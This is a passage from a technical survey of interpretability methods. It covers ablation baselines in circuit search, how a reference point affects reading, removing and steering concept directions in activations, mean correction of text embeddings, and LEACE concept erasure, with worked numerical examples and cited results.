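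The benchmark also does not fully test the best constants. Li and Janson adjust the constants and the circuit together, but this would have taken too much compute for the benchmark, so Mueller and colleagues computed the constants first and then searched for the circuit.

The altered prompt also helps to define the task. Mueller and colleagues point out that if this prompt replaces one name with a random one, the circuit only has to rank the right name above a random name. That is easier than producing the right name from the whole vocabulary.

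### Circuits made of sparse features

Marks and colleagues built circuits from the latents of sparse autoencoders. They studied how Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B choose between singular and plural verbs. Each node was either a latent or an error term, the part of an activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. They used three different baselines:

- To search with pairs of sentences, they replaced a latent's strength with its value on the other sentence, for example "The teachers" instead of "The teacher".
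- To search with single sentences, they set it to zero.
- To test a circuit, they set each node outside it to its average at that token position.

Setting a latent to zero leaves the autoencoder's decoder bias in place. As in an attribution graph, this bias is not a node, so it remains in every circuit, including one with no nodes.

A similar constant remains when an error term is left out of the circuit and fixed at its average. This removes the error's variation but adds its average to the decoder bias. With the best decoder bias, the error averages zero over the autoencoder's training data, but generally not at a single position over a narrow set of sentences. A circuit "without errors" can therefore still contain a correction fitted to the task.

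With error terms included, about 100 nodes explained most of Pythia's performance and about 500 explained most of Gemma's. With circuits of individual neurons, explaining half of the performance took about 1,500 nodes for Pythia and 50,000 for Gemma. Marks and colleagues warn that this comparison is unfair, since an error term is a vector and can carry much more information than a neuron. Removing the error terms in the residual stream severely disrupted the models, while removing those in attention modules and MLPs did less harm.

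The test also excluded the first third of each circuit, because early layers mostly process particular words and the test sentences contained different words from the sentences used in the search. The scores therefore provide little evidence about the early part of the mechanism.

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) used the same ratio and kept Pythia's embeddings and first-layer latents intact. One circuit scored 3.48, so its output was about three and a half times as far from the empty circuit's output as the full model's was. A score this far above 1 could look like strong performance, but it means the circuit fails to match the model. A circuit in Gemma scored 0.07.

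### When two circuits differ

A circuit search can give different circuits even when the replacement stays the same. So if two replacements lead to two circuits, that doesn't necessarily mean that one circuit is wrong or that the model has two mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models for a simple task, copying the token that followed an earlier appearance of the same sequence. They varied how common the tokens were and repeated each search three times.

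The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but edges found with only one group of tokens also helped with the other groups. In the four larger models, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of tokens also gave different circuits, with no sign that these circuits computed anything different.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) varied the replacement values together with other settings, such as how scores were averaged, and found many different circuits for the task with years in GPT-2 small. This shows how unstable the whole procedure is, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the replacement values, because the other settings changed too. They recommend repeating the search on resampled datasets and reporting how much the circuits overlap.

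Li and Subramani found circuits with two attribution methods, both measuring differences from the same altered prompts. For the same task, only 23% of the components that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. A 23% overlap between a mean-ablation circuit and a zero-ablation circuit would therefore not, by itself, be evidence that the replacement mattered. A researcher should first repeat the search with each replacement to see how much the circuits vary, then test each circuit under the other replacement.

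### What a circuit paper should state

A reader can check a circuit only if the paper gives enough detail to rebuild the empty circuit:

- **The baseline.** The paper should state which replacement the researchers used in the search and which in the test, since these often differ. It should also report m(empty) and m(model), because a small difference between them makes the ratio unstable.
- **The data behind any mean.** A mean over prompts for the same task keeps the decision to output a name in the background, while a mean over ordinary text may not. The number of prompts matters too, because a mean over a few prompts is partly a resampled value.
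- **Whether each position has its own mean.** A component whose output depends only on position can stay in the circuit under a single mean, but drops out under separate ones.
- **Where the biases went.** The paper should say whether ablating a head also removes its value bias, and whether decoder biases and the shifts in normalisation layers remain in the empty circuit. It should also list anything else that the test left intact, such as the first token, the early layers or the error terms.

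## Concept directions: measured from zero or from a reference point

Ablating a component removes everything it computes, but researchers often want to change something narrower, such as whether a text sounds positive or negative. Many assume that a model represents such a concept along one direction in its activations. They can then measure how much of the concept an activation contains, add more of it (*steering*), or remove it. They must choose a zero point to measure or remove the concept, but not to add it.

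### Reading, removing and adding

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, point out that researchers use "linear representation" for two different things. Let v be an activation and r a concept's direction. If the amount of the concept is a linear function of v, it is

α = r·v / ‖r‖²,

where ‖r‖ is the length of r. This amount is zero when the activation is zero. If it is an affine function, it is

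α = r·(v − v0) / ‖r‖²,

which is zero at a reference point v0. Marshall and colleagues argue that the linear version assumes without justification that a zero activation means the concept is absent.

In the running example, suppose the concept is "x1 is high". It is present in (5, 0) and (5, 2), whose average is (5, 1), and absent in (3, 0) and (3, 2), whose average is (3, 1). The direction from the second average to the first is r = (2, 0). Measured from zero, the amount of r is 1.5 in the inputs without the concept and 2.5 in the inputs with it, so the concept seems to be present in every input. Measured from (3, 1), the amounts are 0 and 1.

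To remove the concept, split v into a part along r, which is proj(v) = (r·v / ‖r‖²)r, and a part perpendicular to it. Projection through zero subtracts the first part:

v′ = v − proj(v).

Projection about a reference point subtracts only the part of v − v0 that lies along r:

v′ = v − proj(v − v0) = v − proj(v) + proj(v0).

The results differ by proj(v0), which is the same for every input. If v0 is the dataset mean, (4, 1), the difference is (4, 0). Projection through zero turns (5, 2) into (0, 2), and projection about the mean turns it into (4, 2). These are zero ablation and mean ablation applied to a direction instead of a component. As before, projection through zero turns the example unit off on all four inputs, while projection about the mean leaves it on.

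Both projections remove the same information, because their results differ only by a constant shift. But that shift may affect how well later layers process the results. In one recurrent language model, Marshall and colleagues found that the output became incoherent after projection through zero but stayed coherent after projection about a reference point.

Adding a concept doesn't require a reference point. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) considers activations that follow a straight path c + zw as the strength z of a concept increases. Raising z by s adds s·w to the activation, whatever the value of c. *Why Steering Works* (2026) notes that adding a fixed vector amounts to changing the layer's bias.

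### Readouts without a constant

Adding the same number to every score doesn't change their ranking, so an analyst who only ranks inputs can ignore the constant. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for detecting and steering concepts in two Gemma models. Several score an activation by its dot product with a direction, without a constant. Adding one would not affect the benchmark's AUROC measurement, which is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it.

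A constant does matter for a yes-or-no decision. In the example, (3, 0) and (5, 0) lie on the same ray from the origin, so any readout without a constant gives both points scores of the same sign and can't separate low x1 from high x1 at a threshold of zero.

Fitting a readout without a constant can also give the wrong direction. A linear probe is a classifier trained on activations, and Wu and colleagues write theirs as a sigmoid of w·h, with no constant. Trained this way on the four inputs, a probe for high x1 gets weights of about (0.24, −0.49). It depends more on x2 than on x1, although x2 is unrelated to the label, and it ranks only three of the four high–low pairs correctly. With a constant, the probe would use x1 alone and rank all four correctly. The same distortion occurs in a regression forced through the origin. The distortion may be milder in a language model, where a constant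 direction in the activations can serve as the missing constant.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) gives each concept's probe its own offset. Standard steering with such a probe adds only the weight vector, so the offset affects the probe's reading of the concept but not the steering.

There is also more than one reasonable choice of zero point. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) projects activations onto the line through two group means and calls their midpoint the "mean activation". The midpoint equals the dataset mean only if the groups are the same size. If nine tenths of the example's inputs had x1 = 3, the dataset mean of x1 would be 3.2, while the midpoint would still be 4. An input with x1 = 3.5 would then count as high relative to the dataset mean but low relative to the midpoint.

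### Similarity between activations

Cosine similarity measures angles from zero, so a large offset shared by all the vectors makes them look similar. As shown earlier, (3, 0) and (5, 2) have a cosine of 0.93 before centring and −1 after it. The same problem affects text-embedding models, which turn sentences into vectors that can be compared by their cosines. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, found that the average embedding is often far from zero. In one model, each embedding has a length of 1 and their mean has a length of 0.85, so the average cosine between two randomly chosen sentences is 0.85², or about 0.72.

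They compared two corrections. One subtracts the mean from each embedding, and the other projects out the mean's direction. Both then rescale the result to length 1. The projection has to go through zero here, since projecting about the mean would put the offset back. In the example, the corrections give these cosines:

| Pair | Original | Mean subtracted | Mean's direction projected out |
|---|---|---|---|
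| (3, 0) and (5, 2) | 0.93 | −1 | −1 |
| (3, 0) and (3, 2) | 0.83 | 0 | −1 |
| (3, 0) and (5, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Projecting out the mean also discards the variation along it, as does dropping the first principal component of uncentred data. In the example, this leaves only one dimension, so (3, 0) and (5, 0) become identical. An embedding with hundreds of dimensions usually loses a much smaller share of its variation.

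In return, projection tolerates some error in the estimated mean. Suppose the estimate is 10% too long, at (4.4, 1.1). Subtracting it leaves every input off by (−0.4, −0.1), but projection uses only the direction of the mean, which is still correct. An error perpendicular to the mean changes that direction, so it affects both methods. Ren and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, subtraction keeps the whole error while projection keeps only the perpendicular part. Their derivation assumes that embeddings vary mostly perpendicular to the mean.

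In tests on 38 models, with more than 600 tasks per model, correction by projection did better than correction by subtraction on retrieval tasks in 35 models and on classification tasks in 23. Compared with no correction, projection clearly improved classification in 29 models and clearly worsened it in none. It clearly improved retrieval in 22 models and worsened it in four, and five models from one family accounted for about 80% of the total effect on retrieval.

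Sampling error is unlikely to explain why projection did better. Ren and colleagues estimated each mean from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, so for embeddings of length 1, the typical error from random sampling is at most about 0.003. A more likely source of error is that the benchmark's texts have a different mean from Wikipedia's. In one model, putting a classification instruction before each sentence lengthened the mean from 0.85 to 0.93 and turned it by about 30 degrees. Projection uses only the mean's direction, so the turn affects it but the change in length doesn't. Projection may also have done better because it removes some of the variation along the mean. The benchmark scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

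The improvements are small. In a closer comparison of five models, projection raised average scores by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points in the two with the longest means and lowered them by 0.05 points in the one with the shortest. Whitening, a stronger correction, lowered all five models' scores by 0.6 to 5.2 points. Ren and colleagues deliberately added models with long means after seeing early results, so the counts above don't describe embedding models in general.

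### Finding a direction from group means

The simplest way to find a concept's direction is to average the activations of texts that express it. That average contains the shared offset as well as the concept. In the example, the inputs with high x1 average (5, 1), which is mostly the dataset mean, (4, 1). Adding enough of (5, 1) to raise x1 by 2 also raises x2 by 0.4. Adding the difference between the high-x1 and low-x1 means, (2, 0), raises x1 by 2 without changing x2, because the subtraction cancels any vector present in both means.

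On the forum LessWrong, ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, argued that this explains part of the success of an early steering method. The method subtracted the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love". If each is a feature plus a common centre, the difference is

(love + centre) − (hate + centre) = love − hate.

The subtraction removes the centre but also adds a second feature, so the result steers away from hate as well as towards love. Subtracting the average over stories of all kinds from the average over sports stories would instead isolate what is specific to sports. ojorgensen described the evidence as anecdotal and had not yet run a systematic experiment.

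Later that year, Jorgensen and colleagues looked up which words best matched GPT-2 XL's average activations for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories. The top five words were the same for all three genres, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After they subtracted the mean activation over a sample of training text, the top words included "enchanted" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports.

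They also averaged activations from prompts that demonstrate a task, such as naming a country's capital, and added the average to GPT-J's activations to make it perform that task. At layer 15, centring raised average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. It helped at some layers but not others, and the size of a layer's offset didn't seem to predict how much it helped.

Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, repeated the comparison on GPT-J with their best settings for each method. They also tested *conceptors*, matrices that multiply an activation, keep the directions in which a group's activations are large and shrink the others:

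| Method | Antonyms | Country to capital | English to French | Present to past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the group mean | 20.5% | 32.0% | 18.9% | 69.7% |
| Adding the centred mean | 31.2% | 63.9% | 34.3% | 83.3% |
| Conceptor | 52.1% | 81.6% | 59.0% | 91.6% |
| Conceptor, centred | 52.8% | 85.3% | 61.3% | 91.9% |

Centring helps addition far more than it helps conceptors, probably because adding an uncentred mean adds the offset to an activation that already contains it, while an uncentred conceptor mostly preserves the existing offset. For the example's inputs, a conceptor with a typical setting would keep 95% of an activation's component along the mean and 50% of the component perpendicular to it.

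### Which mean to subtract

The comparison group doesn't have to be an opposite. When no matched counterexamples exist, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) subtracts the mean of the whole dataset, including the examples that show the behaviour. This gives the same direction as subtracting the mean of the remaining examples. If a share p of the dataset shows the behaviour, then

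μ₊ − μ = (1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the means with and without it. Only the length changes. In the example, (5, 1) − (4, 1) = (1, 0), half of (2, 0). *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) similarly shows that the difference between two centred steering vectors equals the difference between the two group means, since the overall mean cancels.

Subtracting an average across several groups removes whatever they all share, as with the roles in *The Assistant Axis*. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) compares the mean activation for each of eight emotions with the average of the other seven. The eight resulting vectors add up to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions. The subtraction removes the component common to all eight emotions, which might have separated emotional text from neutral text.

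Removing a shared component can improve a steering direction. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, compared two ways of finding steering directions on the benchmark by Wu and colleagues. Both start with the mean for the target concept. One subtracts the mean of a single set of texts without the concept, and the other subtracts the average of all the concepts' means. The second worked better in all three models they tested. The benchmark's construction may explain why. A separate language model wrote the examples that contain a concept, while the model being steered wrote the examples without one, so the two sets also differ in writing style. The examples for all the concepts share a style, so subtracting their average removes much of the style difference.

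Subtracting a reference point removes only what the groups share. Xenos and colleagues also built a dataset for ten concepts in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. With directions measured from the average over concepts, the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the directions had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic's direction. Projecting out the topic's direction raised the score to 0.583. Their own method, which doesn't need topic labels, scored 0.543. It keeps the directions along which the target concept's activations vary more than those of other concepts.

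The wrong mean can remove the concept itself. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, apply a conceptor C about a reference point c:

h′ = c + C(h − c).

They fitted conceptors to positive texts, negative texts or both, and measured how much of the difference between unseen positive and negative texts fell within each fit's 20 strongest directions. The combined fit did better than the positive-only fit in all 15 combinations of model and concept when each fit was centred on its own mean, but in only four when the fits shared one centre. For sentiment in Gemma 2 2B, using the shared centre raised the positive-only fit from 52% to 78%, while the combined fit stayed at about 75%. Subtracting the positive texts' own mean removes their displacement from the shared centre, which is part of the difference being sought. Subtracting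 each model's own mean would remove a fine-tuning shift in much the same way.

The reference point also determines which way an intervention pushes. Adding a fixed vector moves every activation in the same direction, so in these experiments it strengthened positive sentiment and weakened negative sentiment. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues instead added a multiple of C(h − c), which pushes activations on opposite sides of the reference point c in opposite directions. This strengthened a classifier's average evidence for both opposites in all 30 conditions when c was midway between them, and in seven when c was midway between one of them and neutral text. The second setup also changes C, so the reference point may not explain the whole difference.

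### Erasing a concept with the least change

Concept erasure tries to make a concept unreadable while changing the activations as little as possible. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, solved this problem for linear classifiers. They proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant prediction if and only if every class has the same mean activation. "Better" means a lower average loss, for any loss that is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the classifier's score, such as the cross-entropy loss normally used in training. Equal means are sufficient because the average of a convex loss over a class is at least the loss at the class mean. So if all the class means coincide, the classifier can do no better than if every activation were the same vector.

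An eraser of the form Ax + b satisfies this condition if A removes the covariance between the activations and the class labels. The constant b has no effect on covariance, so it isn't needed for the guarantee. It matters for keeping the change small. The average squared change splits into two parts:

average of ‖A(x − μ) − (x − μ)‖² + ‖Aμ + b − μ‖².

The second part is the squared shift in the mean activation, and b = μ − Aμ makes it zero. The best eraser is therefore affine and leaves the dataset mean unchanged. In the example, erasing "x1 is high" replaces x1 with 4, which gives an average squared change of 1. Without b, the eraser would replace x1 with 0, and the average squared change would be 17.

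The full formula is

LEACE(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

W whitens the activations, P projects onto the directions that correlate with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. Whitening matters when coordinates are correlated. Suppose that, measured from their means, the second coordinate is a random 1 or −1 and the first is the second plus a label of 1 or −1. Only the first coordinate's mean differs between the classes, so an ordinary projection would set it to zero, which makes an average squared change of 2. LEACE recovers the label by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, and removes only the label from the first coordinate, which makes an average squared change of 1.

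*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to steering. Suppose an analyst wants to change one group's activations so that their mean matches another group's. Adding the difference between the two means to every activation in the first group does this with the smallest possible average squared change, which equals the squared distance between the means. This gives a justification for steering with a difference of means, though the analyst has to know which activations belong to the first group.

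Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Linear classifiers could then predict gender only at chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also erased parts of speech at every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while an earlier method with no constant term raised it to 3.24. The earlier method also doesn't account for correlations between coordinates, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the constant term.

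The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear functions of the activations, including the rest of the network. As shown earlier, if two classes have equal means but different spreads, a ReLU can make their means differ, so a linear classifier can tell them apart again. Belrose and colleagues therefore fitted a new eraser at each layer, using activations that the earlier erasers had already changed.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still help tell two classes apart when their means are equal. Suppose one class always scores 0, while the other scores 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both average zero, yet a random member of the second class outranks the first 90% of the time. Equal means over a whole dataset can also hide differences within groups. If women's activations lie above men's among nurses and equally far below them among surgeons, the overall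 means may match while gender remains readable within each profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasure over the whole dataset from erasure within each category of the task.
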